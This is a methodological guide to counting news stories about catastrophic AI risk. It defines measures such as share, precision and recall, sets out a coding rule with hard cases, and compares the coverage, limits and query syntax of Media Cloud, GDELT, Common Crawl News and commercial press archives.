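# Counting news coverage of catastrophic AI risk with Media Cloud, GDELT and press archives

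## What a count of news stories measures

A news-volume series records how many stories on a subject a set of news outlets published each day, month or year. Economists built some of the best-known series. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2015) counted the articles in ten US newspapers each month from 1985 that used words for the economy, policy and uncertainty together. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tracks the yearly share of *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk. Catastrophic AI risk is a narrower subject than AI risk as a whole. It is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass deaths, and it excludes bias, fraud and job loss.

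It is easy to chart the number of news stories that match a search, but harder to say what that number measures. Media Cloud, an open archive of online news, and GDELT, a project that monitors news sites around the world, accept search words and return matching stories with their dates. Commercial archives such as Factiva and LexisNexis do the same for subscribers.

### Writing, copies and readers

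Suppose a Reuters reporter writes a story about a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and 40 newspapers publish it online almost unchanged. Agency text reused in this way is called wire copy. There are now 41 copies of the story, but only one newsroom decided that the subject deserved a reporter's time. The number of people who read it might be a few hundred or a few million.

When 40 outlets reprint a story, an archive that holds the original and all the reprints will return 41 stories. The count therefore measures how many copies were published, at least by the outlets in the archive. Removing the duplicates reduces the count to one, which is closer to a measure of what journalists chose to write, though the 40 editors who ran the story also made a choice. Researchers can't determine the number of readers from the archive, however they process it.

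Watts, Rothschild and Mobius (2021), in *Measuring the news and its impact on democracy*, divide the life of a news story into production, distribution and consumption, absorption, and action, each with its own kind of data. They place Media Cloud and GDELT in the production layer. They estimate that television accounted for about five times as much American news consumption as online news did, and that three in four Americans spent less than 30 seconds a day reading news online. An archive of web articles could therefore hold many stories that few people saw.

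Measuring exposure requires records of what individuals read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) uses reading logs to rank 58 topics by the number of distinct readers who opened at least one article mainly about each. Such logs don't show what readers take away from the coverage. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) studies that through survey experiments in which people saw different headlines about AI.

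*News ecosystem dynamics* (Gravino, Prevedello and Brugnoli, 2024) compared three series for the same keywords in Italy between December 2019 and August 2020: posts by the main news outlets on Facebook and Twitter, users' shares of those posts, and Google searches. The monthly values correlated strongly, but the calculation pooled keywords as different as "coronavirus" and "serie A", the football league. A huge subject tends to be huge in all three series, which raises the correlation whether or not the series move together within one subject. The study also found that the series for a keyword were stable or unstable in the same months more often than chance would produce. This is some reason to treat a surge in stories as a rough sign of a surge in interest, but not to assume that twice as many stories means twice as many readers.

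### The basic measures

In a hypothetical month, the chosen outlets publish 50,000 stories, of which 150 are about catastrophic AI risk. A search returns 200 stories, and someone who reads them finds that 120 are about the subject and 80 are not. The search missed the other 30 relevant stories because they used words that were not in the query.

| Measure | Definition or formula | In the invented month |
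|---|---|---|
| Hit | A story that the search returns, relevant or not | A film review containing "AI apocalypse" is a hit |
| Raw count | Number of hits in the period | 200 |
| Share | Hits ÷ all stories the same outlets published in the period | 200 ÷ 50,000 = 0.4% |
| Precision | Relevant hits ÷ hits | 120 ÷ 200 = 0.60 |
| Recall | Relevant hits ÷ all relevant stories | 120 ÷ 150 = 0.80 |

The share adjusts for changes in how much outlets publish each month. Baker and colleagues divide each newspaper's raw count by the total number of articles it published that month, and the GDELT Project's *A Simple Narrative Measure Of Economic Uncertainty And Economic Policy Uncertainty* does the same by country and day. If hits rise from 200 to 300 while total output doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 articles, the raw count rises by half but the share falls from 0.4% to 0.3%. Both figures are correct,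 because the count measures how much there was to read on the subject and the share measures how much of the news it made up. A share can also fall because outlets published more about a war or an election, even if editors have not lost interest in AI.

The denominator, the total number of articles, also needs a definition. *The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026), which measures geopolitical risk using three US newspapers, counts only articles with at least seven common words. This keeps classified advertisements and tables of contents out of the total.

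Precision and recall describe the quality of a search. *Validation of Database Search Terms for Content Analysis* (2006) applied both to a search for news about cancer. Raising one usually lowers the other. For example, adding "apocalypse" to a list of search terms will find some relevant stories the list had missed, but also many stories about films. Völker, Hirschauer and colleagues (2025), in *Search term validation in agricultural economics*, combine the two in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In the invented month, the F1 score is 0.69.

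For a time series, F1 conceals something important. With precision 0.60 and recall 0.80, the raw count is a third too high (200 hits for 150 relevant stories). Swap the two values and F1 stays the same, but the raw count comes out a quarter too low. The useful relation is

relevant stories = hits × precision ÷ recall

which gives 200 × 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 150. It follows that hits can grow at the same rate as real coverage only while the ratio of precision to recall stays put. If hits double to 400 the next month while precision falls to 0.30 and recall does not change, the outlets published 150 relevant stories again, and the doubling on the chart is spurious. Researchers estimate precision and recall by reading samples of stories, and a single estimate for a ten-year series cannot reveal a drift of this kind.

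### A coding rule

All of this assumes that someone can say which stories are "truly about" the subject. Coding rules are written instructions for deciding this, and they can be long. The students who checked articles for Baker and colleagues used a 65-page manual.

A standard wording exists for extinction and loss of control. A large survey of AI researchers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) puts the same question to 241 language models. Usage elsewhere is looser. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), people who give a probability of "doom" may also mean the collapse of civilisation, which the mass-deaths part of the definition would cover in practice.

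"Deaths on a mass scale" needs a numerical threshold. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the harm must come from a single incident, and contrasts the law's focus with concerns about bias, misinformation and privacy. The definition used here concerns only deaths, so it leaves out injury and property damage and keeps the threshold of more than 50 people. That is low for a subject that includes human extinction, but because legislators chose the number, nobody building a series can adjust it to produce a more appealing trend.

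A story counts as being about catastrophic AI risk if it meets four conditions:

- AI, existing or expected, is the cause of the harm or an aid without which the harm would be much less likely.
- The harm is human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or more than 50 deaths in a single incident.
- The story treats the harm as a question about the real world. Fiction, reviews and obituaries do not count unless they discuss a present risk.
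- The harm is the main subject: it appears in the headline or the opening paragraphs, and the story would collapse without it.

The third condition adapts an instruction from Iacoviello and Tong, who tell the language model that scores their articles to give films, books, anniversaries and obituaries a zero unless they explicitly mention current risks. Coders record stance separately, so a story that rejects the idea of catastrophic AI risk can meet all four conditions.

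No domain or combination of domains in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI dangers, matches catastrophic AI risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted news stories into the repository's seven risk domains. In the domain covering AI safety, failures and limitations, left-leaning US outlets wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails, while right-leaning outlets wrote about the destruction of humanity. Stories about AI advising terrorists on biological weapons fell under another domain, misuse, along with disinformation.

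Some evidence also suggests that the line between catastrophic and everyday harms is a natural one. Hoes and Gilardi used factor analysis, which identifies survey answers that vary together, and found that existential and immediate risks were distinct. But they studied survey respondents, and a news story can easily discuss both kinds of risk.

### Six hard cases

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) is an ordinary news report of the statement's publication and meets every condition. It reports that others endorse the statement but does not endorse it itself.

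Every keyword search will return film reviews as false hits. KQED's *Sam Rockwell Amusingly Battles an AI Apocalypse* has the phrase "AI apocalypse" in its headline, and Engadget's review of the same film, *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die rails against AI in style*, contains the phrase "humanity-ending AI". Such reviews fail the third condition. A review that spent half its length on whether the plot could come true would pass, and coders would then have to decide whether its main subject was the film or the danger.

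A lawsuit claiming that a chatbot contributed to a user's suicide falls below the floor, even though it concerns a real death and many readers would call it more serious than any forecast. A report on 60 such suits would also fall below it, because they describe separate deaths rather than one incident. The word "catastrophic" affects the count most by excluding these stories, and a researcher who wants them should count them as a separate series.

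An opinion article by a biologist who warns that AI could help a small group make a pandemic virus counts under the mass-deaths condition, even though it may not mention extinction and the AI it describes obeys its user perfectly. A rule based only on "extinction" and "rogue AI" would exclude it. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* lists help with weapons, including biological ones, among the risks the law covers, alongside autonomous crime and loss of control.

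A long profile of a technology executive includes one sentence reporting that the executive once put the chance of human extinction from AI at ten per cent. The profile would still be complete without that sentence, so although it mentions the subject, it fails the fourth condition.

People's instincts differ most on whether to count articles that ridicule catastrophic AI risk. Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) and *We're all going to die, but not from AI* are both about that risk from their first words, so both count. An editor gave the subject space, and a count that left out hostile articles would measure agreement rather than coverage. Some dismissals are harder to classify. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. Two careful coders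 could disagree about whether its main subject is doomsday or today's risks.

Disputes like that are a reason to test the rule before using it. Völker and colleagues had three people code the same 100 articles independently, revised the rule, and repeated this on new samples until Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, reached 0.8.

### Mentions, main subject and endorsement

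The six cases give three different totals, depending on what the coder records.

| Story | Mentions it | Is mainly about it | Endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report of the 2023 statement | yes | yes | no |
| Film review | no | no | no |
| Lawsuit over a suicide | no | no | no |
| Bioweapon warning | yes | yes | yes |
| Profile with one sentence | yes | no | no |
| Article ridiculing the idea | yes | yes | no |
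| Total | 4 | 3 | 1 |

If a loose search returned all six stories, its precision would be 67%, 50% or 17%, depending on the coding rule. A published precision figure therefore means little without the rule used to calculate it.

Real archives show gaps of similar size. In *Noise Pollution*, a study of climate coverage, coders read 500 articles returned by a search for "climate change" or "global warming". Climate change was the main topic of 283 of them, or 56.6%; the rest mentioned it only in passing or as a comparison, or did not cover it. A narrower search, designed to find articles mainly about climate change, cut the collection from 97,828 to 45,532. Coverage rose and fell in much the same way over five years in both collections, but the peak moved from January to June 2017. Anyone who attributed the January peak to an event that month would have been at least partly explaining passing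 mentions. The narrower search also made errors, with precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.83.

A mention series and a main-subject series can also diverge for years. Once a danger is familiar, reporters refer to it in half a sentence, and mentions keep rising after the number of stories devoted to it has levelled off. Iacoviello and Tong score each article from 0 to 1 instead of making a yes-or-no choice. Of the articles that passed their keyword filter, 26% scored above zero but only about 9% scored above 0.5. Their score combines how grave the danger is with how central it is to the article, so it does not separate out the articles that are mainly about the danger.

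News reports seldom take a position, so a count over time of stories that endorse the idea of catastrophic AI risk would mostly reflect the opinion pages. Stories can also take more than two stances. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) lists four common narratives, including an "accelerationist" one that treats the dangers as minimal and a "balanced" one that wants rules for both existential and immediate risks. A story could follow either narrative and still be mainly about catastrophic AI risk.

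Once the rule is fixed, the first step is to choose the outlets and archive, because they determine the denominator of every share. The second is to search the archive, using a search whose precision and recall have been tested on that archive, since the results don't carry over to others. The third is to remove copies, so that one agency story is not classified 40 times. People or a model then classify the remaining hits to separate the stories mainly about the subject from the rest. The last step is to correct for coverage changes, meaning changes in what the archive holds rather than in what outlets publish. An archive that adds 500 local newspapers in March will show more stories about AI in April, even if those outlets publish no more of them than before.

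## Open databases: Media Cloud, GDELT and Common Crawl News

Anyone can use Media Cloud, GDELT and Common Crawl News for free. All three use software to find new pages on news sites and copy or process them, but they produce different things. Media Cloud produces a searchable archive of stories. GDELT produces several kinds of data, only some of which count stories. Common Crawl publishes the pages as it found them, and users have to build their own search. The same search words would give a different number in each, and those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how the pages were collected and processed.

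### Media Cloud

Researchers at Harvard started Media Cloud in the early 2000s, and its archive dates from 2008. A non-profit and two universities now run it and have rebuilt it almost from scratch. They switched off the old system in December 2023 and finished reprocessing the old stories in September 2025. *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, which held over 1.8 billion stories in December 2025 and was growing by almost 400,000 a day. Older tutorials for Media Cloud's Explorer and Topic Mapper tools no longer apply.

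Media Cloud finds stories through RSS feeds, which are files where many news sites list their newest pages for other programs to read. As RSS feeds became less common, it added support for Google News sitemaps, which are similar lists that many sites keep for Google. Its software rereads each list at intervals that depend on how quickly the list changes, aiming for between 33% and 66% of the links to be new at each visit. Visiting too rarely could miss stories that come and go between visits, while visiting too often would burden the publisher's server for little gain. A story that never appears in a feed or sitemap will normally be missing from Media Cloud, even if the outlet displayed it prominently.

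The software then downloads each page and tries again later if the download fails. A news page contains menus, advertisements and links to other stories as well as the article. If that extra text stayed in, a football report beside a link headlined "AI could wipe out humanity" would match a search for those words. Extraction programs remove it, though they make mistakes. Other programs work out the title, language and publication date. Media Cloud identifies a story by its web address after removing common tracking codes. Two links to the same page therefore count once, but the same agency text on two newspapers' sites counts twice.

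Each source in Media Cloud is, with a few exceptions, a single web domain. In the old system a source was a set of feeds, so a researcher could follow the opinion pages of the *New York Times* separately from its news. Separating them now requires a slower search on patterns in the web address. An outlet's total for AI risk can therefore mix news reports with opinion columns. When an outlet changes its domain, as the Huffington Post did, the Media Cloud team can link the old and new ones. Without that link, the data would seem to show one outlet disappearing and another starting.

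The directory's count of more than 1.1 million sources overstates the archive's breadth. About 95% of them have fewer than 100 stories each, mostly because an older tool saved pages from them while following links about a particular topic. Only about 26,000 sources are live, meaning they regularly provide new stories, and the directory records a country for just 41% of these.

Most users therefore search a collection, which is a curated list of sources, such as one country's national newspapers. There are 1,931 collections. Most are small, with a median of 6 sources, but a few large ones raise the average to 78. More than 1,500 are geographic, and together these cover over 28,000 sources. Bermejo and colleagues warn that a collection's quality depends on whether researchers have used it lately. Searching the whole archive also picks up four very large news aggregators, including Google and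 Yahoo, that the curated collections leave out.

Users search Media Cloud by entering words, a date range, and the sources or collections to include. Media Cloud's *Search Tool Guide* says the results include a total for the whole period, a daily chart, a small sample of matching stories, and the languages and outlets with the most hits. The total and the chart can show the number of hits or the percentage of stories. The percentage is the share as defined earlier, and Media Cloud is the only one of the three databases that calculates it correctly for a chosen set of outlets without extra work. The list of top outlets is worth checking every time because it shows whether a single website produced half the hits.

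Users can download the daily figures and a complete list of links to the matching stories, or fetch them with a program, within a weekly quota of searches. Media Cloud stores and searches the text of the articles but doesn't share it because of copyright concerns. To measure precision, a researcher therefore has to go back to the publishers' sites, where some of the pages will have disappeared or moved behind a paywall. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the full text of about 42 million Media Cloud articles from the first half of 2020. But Ethan Zuckerman, who co-wrote the paper, is also one of the people behind Media Cloud, and the public tools offer no similar access.

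About 44% of the stories are in English. Media Cloud doesn't translate, so finding Spanish stories requires Spanish search terms, and it doesn't properly support searches in languages with logographic scripts, such as Chinese. Paywalls and blocks keep out an unknown number of stories. The archive's total volume has been falling since 2022, and its team has not established why.

### GDELT's events and themes

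GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone) is the name for so many products that a researcher who writes only "we used GDELT data" has explained very little about how they counted.

GDELT's oldest product is its event database, which goes back to 1979. A program reads news reports and records who did what to whom, where and when, using a coding scheme called Conflict and Mediation Event Observations (CAMEO). Political scientists designed it for events such as protests, arrests, negotiations and military attacks. It doesn't fit a report that a computer scientist thinks AI could kill everyone. At best, the program will record that somebody made a statement, with no field to show that the statement was about AI.

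The event database also uses the wrong unit for counting coverage. Each row represents an event, and one article can produce several rows or none. The University of North Texas notes that since April 2013 GDELT has filed events by the date it found them in the news, not the date they happened. That date suits a series about coverage. Bermejo and colleagues, who run an alternative to GDELT and so aren't neutral, add that it suffers from duplicated and misclassified events. Even without those errors, the database would count events rather than articles.

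Khoo and Datta (2023) had the same difficulty in *Perspectives of Global and Hong Kong's Media on China's Belt and Road*, although their subject is far closer to ordinary diplomacy than AI is. They wanted to follow coverage of China's Belt and Road Initiative, an infrastructure programme, but the event database had no keyword for it, so they used GDELT's article search instead.

The Global Knowledge Graph is more useful for counting news coverage because it describes articles. For each article, it records the people, organisations and places mentioned, a score for emotional tone, and a set of themes. A theme is a heading that GDELT assigns automatically when an article contains certain phrases or names, and a single theme can have hundreds or thousands of these. According to *Data Sources*, an independent guide to GDELT, the first version covers 2013 to February 2015 and the second runs from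 then on.

A theme is in effect a dictionary that somebody else wrote. It saves work on a large, settled subject such as terrorism. For catastrophic AI risk, the theme's phrases would have to match the coding rule, which includes bioweapon warnings and excludes film reviews. A theme for AI in general would also bring in product launches. The Knowledge Graph is more useful as a first filter, or as a rough guide to the years before GDELT's article search begins.

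### GDELT's article search

GDELT's third product, the DOC 2.0 API, is a search engine for the text of online news. Programs can request data from it directly, and there is also a browser version called GDELT Summary.

The search engine covers English machine translations of news in 65 other languages, so an English phrase can find articles from Brazil or Turkey. Translation adds another source of error, because a search for "existential risk" may miss a Turkish article if the translation program chose "danger to our existence" instead. Precision and recall measured on English articles may therefore be wrong for translated ones. Users can avoid this problem by restricting the search to articles originally in English.

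Two output modes are useful for a time series. TimelineVolRaw returns the number of matching articles in each period and the total number GDELT monitored, labelled "norm". TimelineVol returns the matching articles as a share of that total. The time steps are days for any span longer than a week.

The GDELT Project's *GDELT DOC 2.0 API Debuts* describes TimelineVol's denominator as all the articles GDELT monitored worldwide. Suppose a newspaper publishes 300 articles in a day and 6 of them, or 2%, match the search. GDELT monitored roughly 530,000 articles a day in the first half of 2023, based on counts in *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026), so TimelineVol would report about 0.001% for a search limited to that newspaper. The small size of this figure is harmless, but the figure would also fall if GDELT began monitoring a thousand new sites in India, even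 if the newspaper hadn't changed.

To get around this, the user can request two raw timelines for each outlet, one for the search words and one for everything from that outlet, and divide the first by the second. With 30 outlets that means 60 timelines, each of which could fail separately.

Another option smooths the timeline with a moving average of up to 30 steps. According to the documentation, this shifts peaks to the right, by up to several weeks at the heaviest setting. Smoothing should therefore be off when checking whether coverage rose before or after the statement of 30 May 2023.

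The date limits are easy to get wrong because GDELT's own pages contradict each other. The original documentation describes searches back to January 2017, but its list of settings repeatedly gives a limit of three months. A later post, GDELT Project's *DOC 2.0 Updates*, clarifies that timelines can start on 1 January 2017 or later, while article lists and other outputs cover only the last three months of the requested period. *Data Sources* still gives three months as the limit for the whole interface, and a reader who relied on it would wrongly rule out GDELT for a long series.

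An article list can contain at most 250 articles. To collect every hit from a busy year, the user has to divide the year into periods short enough to stay below the cap. Khoo and Datta searched 2017 to September 2023 one day at a time. A broad search on AI might match more than 250 articles in a single day when coverage is intense. The raw timeline gives the day's total, so the user can check whether the list is complete.

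A more serious limit in 2026 has been capacity. The GDELT Project's *Scaling GDELT For A New Era* reported that demand had outgrown the project's search system, which was turning away requests at busy times. The project planned to move everything to Spanner, a Google database, starting with television news, then online news, and finally the interfaces that programs use. The move was still under way when the project published *Using The New Web NGrams Dataset To Find Relevant Coverage*, whose sample files date from 30 June 2026. That post asks researchers to download files of phrases instead of using the search interfaces where they can. Programs that still use the article search need to distinguish a refused request from a day without hits, or the overload will appear on the chart as a loss of interest in AI.

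### GDELT's word files

The fourth product is a set of files listing the words in each article. GDELT's 2019 version gave word frequencies without linking them to articles, so a user could see that a word was spreading but not where. GDELT Project's *Announcing The New Web News NGrams 3.0 Dataset* describes a replacement that runs from 1 January 2020 and covers 152 languages. For each word in an article, it gives up to about seven words on either side, the article's web address, and which tenth of the article the word appears in.

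A program can find "human extinction" by looking for entries where the word is "human" and the text that follows starts with "extinction". To find articles that also mention artificial intelligence, it searches for that phrase in the same way and keeps the web addresses that appear in both sets of results. It must count each address once, since GDELT warns of many duplicates, especially in the older files. It must also handle punctuation, because the files record "extinction" with and without a trailing comma as different words.

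Unlike the article search, the files preserve capital letters, which separates "AI" from "ai", an everyday word in French and Italian. They also record where words appear in an article, so a researcher can require the danger to appear in the first tenth. This is a crude test of whether the danger is the main subject, but it comes closer to the coding rule than a search that ignores position. A program can also join the overlapping snippets to recover most of an article's text, which neither Media Cloud nor GDELT's article search provides.

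A separate list of the articles GDELT has found provides the denominator. GDELT Project's *GDELT Article List Historical Backfile* extends that list back to the same starting date, 1 January 2020. A researcher can count each outlet's articles in the list and compute a true share. The main obstacle is the size of the data. UC San Diego Library tells users to expect 2.5 terabytes for each year of raw GDELT data. Google also hosts the files on BigQuery, a service for searching large tables, with one tebibyte of free queries a month.

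The emergency files of 2026 are simpler. Each lists four-word phrases, the number of times each phrase appears in an article, and a reference number that leads to the article's title and address. One entry can hold "risk of human extinction" but not "risk of extinction from AI", which has five words. The files don't record where in an article a phrase appears. GDELT describes them as temporary and mentions no files for earlier years, so they could extend an existing series but not start one.

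| GDELT product | What one record describes | Earliest date | Use for counting AI-risk stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event database | An event between actors | 1979 | None |
| Global Knowledge Graph | An article and its automatic labels | 2013 | Rough filter |
| Article search | An article that matches the search | January 2017 for timelines | Good, if the service responds |
| Web News NGrams 3.0 | A word and its surroundings | January 2020 | Good, for those who can program |
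| Four-word phrase files | A phrase in an article | 2026 | Recent months only |

### Common Crawl News

Common Crawl is a non-profit that copies a large part of the public web and gives the copies away. News changes too quickly for its monthly schedule, so in 2016 Common Crawl set up a separate crawler for news sites. It publishes the results as WARC files, which each bundle many web pages in their original code. The news collection has no search box, list of outlets by country or daily count.

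Khoo and Datta considered using this archive for their Belt and Road study but decided that extracting the relevant articles would take too much time and money. Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026), in *Infini-News*, processed the entire archive. They read through 180 terabytes of files, separated the article text from the rest of each page, and extracted titles, authors and dates. They used three different programs to identify languages. They assigned countries to websites from clues such as the domain ending or the publisher's postal address, which gave a country for 83.4% of articles. In a test on 225 sites, 88.8% of the countries assigned were correct. They also built an index that finds any string of characters within milliseconds and covers 1.357 billion articles from August 2016 to April 2026.

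Researchers can download the processed articles if they have an institutional affiliation and state a research purpose. This makes Infini-News the best open option for anyone who needs to read or classify full text. But charts from the fast index can easily mislead. *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world*, a University of Graz post by one of its creators, explains that the index counts occurrences, not articles, so a story that uses the word "extinction" nine times adds nine to the total. Because the index works on characters, "AI" also matches the beginning of "AIDS" and "AIR" in a capitalised headline. The yearly charts use the crawl date, which is usually close to the publication date.

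To count stories, the user has to take the article identifiers behind the matches and count each one once. Combining "artificial intelligence" with "human extinction" means comparing two sets of identifiers, much as with GDELT's word files. Lazzaroni and colleagues kept duplicate articles in the index to let others study how text spreads, so any count from it also includes copies.

Infini-News has about 1.36 billion articles, against 1.12 billion for the same period in Factiva, a commercial archive, but it isn't necessarily better for studying the press. Common Crawl has no rule for what counts as a news outlet and favours sites with machine-readable feeds. Two-thirds of the domains in Infini-News fall outside the million most popular on the web, and the archive lacks the paywalled articles of premium newspapers. In a 48-hour sample from June 2022, Lazzaroni and colleagues found 10,874 articles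 containing "climate change". Limiting the count to 154 publishers that the makers of another tool had chosen by hand reduced it to 413, a 26-fold difference.

The monthly volume also drops from mid-2023. Around that time, many publishers began to block crawlers that collect material for AI companies, including Common Crawl's. Lazzaroni and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the blocking caused the drop.

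### How much GDELT and Common Crawl overlap

El Ouadi and Beskow compared Common Crawl News and GDELT for January to June 2023 and found that the two archives were similar in size but drew mostly on different domains. Common Crawl News had 103.9 million articles from 27,032 domains, and GDELT had 96.4 million from 63,325. Only 4,626 domains appeared in both, or 5.4% of all the domains in the two archives together. The ten domains with the most articles in each archive had only one in common, an Italian site called Zazoom.

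The overlap is measured as a share of domains, so a village news site has the same weight as the BBC. El Ouadi and Beskow write that 46% of the GDELT dataset comes from domains with ten or fewer articles. This must mean 46% of domains, because even if all 63,325 domains had contributed ten articles each, they would account for less than 1% of all articles. The equivalent figure for Common Crawl was 28%. Tiny sites that only one crawler visited could therefore explain much of the low overlap, without having much effect on a count of AI-risk stories.

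The matching may also contain an error. In the published list of top domains, several Common Crawl addresses begin with "www." and none of the GDELT addresses do. If El Ouadi and Beskow compared them in that form, they would have treated the same newspaper as two different domains. The six domains they found in both top hundreds all lack the prefix, which is what such a mismatch would produce. We can't be sure because they don't describe how they prepared the addresses, but 5.4% is probably too low. Either way, a researcher can't assume an outlet is in both archives and has to look it up by name.

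El Ouadi and Beskow also found many pages in Common Crawl News that are not news. Nike's website contributed over 92,000 pages, mostly product announcements. The largest domain was a section of the French newspaper *Le Figaro* whose name suggests a company directory, and another domain in the top ten appears to carry the paper's property listings. These two domains supplied 1.9 million pages, or 1.8% of the collection. Pages like these rarely mention human extinction, so they add almost no hits but considerably enlarge the denominator. A share calculated over the whole collection would partly depend on how many of them it includes.

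### One query in two languages

The following search looks for English stories that mention both artificial intelligence and one of three phrases about catastrophe. The phrases are only an illustration, and a real dictionary would need more of them and a test of each. In Media Cloud the query is:

```
("artificial intelligence" OR superintelligence) AND ("human extinction" OR "existential risk" OR "wipe out humanity") AND language:en
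```

In GDELT it is:

```
("artificial intelligence" OR superintelligence) ("human extinction" OR "existential risk" OR "wipe out humanity") sourcelang:english
```

Both queries require at least one term from each pair of brackets. GDELT uses a space where Media Cloud uses AND, and it doesn't allow brackets inside brackets. The quotation marks matter in both. According to Media Cloud's *Advanced Search Query Guide*, adjacent words without quotation marks only need to appear somewhere in the same story, so a story about a bank could satisfy the second bracket by mentioning "credit risk" in one paragraph and an "existential crisis" in another.

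Media Cloud users pick the outlets and dates from menus instead of writing them into the query. In GDELT, the outlet or country goes into the query, and the dates are separate settings. For May and June 2023, a user would set the mode to TimelineVolRaw, the format to CSV, the start to 20230501000000 and the end to 20230630235959. GDELT then returns a table with the number of matching articles and the worldwide total for each day.

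Some search operators differ between Media Cloud and GDELT. To find two words within ten words of each other, the query is `"intelligence extinction"~10` in Media Cloud and `near10:"intelligence extinction"` in GDELT. These searches aren't equivalent, because GDELT adds to the distance when the words appear in the opposite order and may count punctuation marks as words. Media Cloud also supports `extinct*`, which matches any word that begins with "extinct". GDELT's documentation lists no such wildcard, so the user has to write out each form.

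Media Cloud and GDELT each have a rough way to exclude passing mentions. In Media Cloud, `article_title:extinction` restricts the search to headlines. It would find DW's report on the 2023 statement, whose headline contains "risk of extinction", but not an article headlined "Could AI kill us all?" GDELT's operator `repeat3:"extinction"` requires the word to appear at least three times in an article, which could admit a long magazine profile but exclude a short news item entirely about extinction. Adding either filter changes what the series measures, so two charts are hard to compare if only one uses it.

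### Choosing among them

Media Cloud is the natural place to start for measuring the share of stories in a known group of outlets that are about catastrophic AI risk. It has the right denominator, its searchable archive of stories goes back furthest, and it needs no programming. Somebody has to open the links to find out how many of the hits are about the subject.

GDELT can show whether attention rose in many countries and languages at roughly the same time, which is hard to do with Media Cloud. It can also do so almost immediately, while Media Cloud takes about a day to add a story. GDELT is weaker for measuring what share of news concerns a topic. If 0.2% of its articles concerned AI catastrophe, that would be the share for the mix of sites GDELT monitored that month, not for the world's news.

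The processed version of Common Crawl News is suited to questions that require reading the articles, such as how many stories present the danger as real and how many ridicule it. Lazzaroni and colleagues have promised only yearly updates, so it is poorly suited to following the news as it happens. It also has nothing from before August 2016, so it doesn't cover the reaction to Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning that AI could end the human race.

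A sensible check is to run the same search for the same outlets in two of the databases. If a rise appears in only one, it is more likely to come from how that database collects articles than from what journalists published. But agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems, because a publisher that blocks one crawler will often block others. Many publishers introduced these blocks in the second half of 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, and an outlet that blocked both crawlers would disappear from both databases together.

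## Commercial archives: Factiva, LexisNexis and ProQuest

Media Cloud, GDELT and Common Crawl News collect what their software can reach on the web. Commercial archives receive articles from publishers under contract, so paywalls and crawler blocks don't affect them, but an archive can lose a whole newspaper when a contract expires.

Dow Jones, the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, runs Factiva. LexisNexis sells several news products, including Nexis Uni, the standard one for universities. ProQuest sells newspaper databases, including U.S. Newsstream, and TDM Studio (for "text and data mining"), a workspace where researchers can analyse articles in bulk. Most researchers get access to these through a university library.

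The contracts usually cover back issues and articles from the printed paper. Gilbert, Kim and colleagues found in *Evaluation of six news aggregator databases* that most of the archives' records go back to the 1980s. A series on AI risk can therefore start decades before Media Cloud's first stories in 2008.

The archives are weak on outlets that exist only online. Gilbert and colleagues cite a 2020 study of 47 such outlets, of which only 14 had any articles in Factiva, Nexis Uni, U.S. Newsstream or NewsBank's Access World News. A search of all four could therefore miss an online-only technology site that writes about AI every day.

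An archive can also lack some of a newspaper's articles. A publisher can license only text it has the rights to, which may exclude freelance pieces and agency reports. *How to get rid of the Noise in the Corpus*, a 2011 study, attributes the loss of certain types of article from newspaper archives to changing copyright conditions. If 40 newspapers printed the same Reuters story, a commercial archive might hold far fewer than 40 copies. The Center for Research Libraries notes that Factiva may have all of a publication's articles, a selection, or only abstracts, depending on the publisher. Whole years can also be missing. U.S. Newsstream has the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* from 1988 but nothing for 1991.

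### Which newspapers each archive has

In each archive, Gilbert and colleagues looked up the ten American newspapers with the largest circulation in 2023 and 25 regional ones. The table shows when full text begins for some of the largest papers and how many papers in each group have current full text.

| Newspaper | Factiva | Nexis Uni | U.S. Newsstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1980 | 1980 | 1980 |
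| *Wall Street Journal* | 1979 | Abstracts only | 1984 |
| *Washington Post* | 1977 | None | 1987 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 1985 | Last six months only | 1985 |
| *New York Post* | 1997 | None | Index entries only, to 2019 |
| Ten largest papers | 10 | 2, plus six months of a third | 9 |
| 25 regional papers | 24 | 7 | 10 |

In one place Gilbert and colleagues credit ProQuest with 20 of the regional papers, but their own title-by-title list supports a figure near 10.

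A database can list a newspaper without making the full text of its articles searchable. Nexis Uni lists the *Wall Street Journal*, but searches cover only the abstracts. A search for "human extinction" would miss an article that brings it up in the fourth paragraph, so recall would be much lower for the *Journal* than for the *New York Times*.

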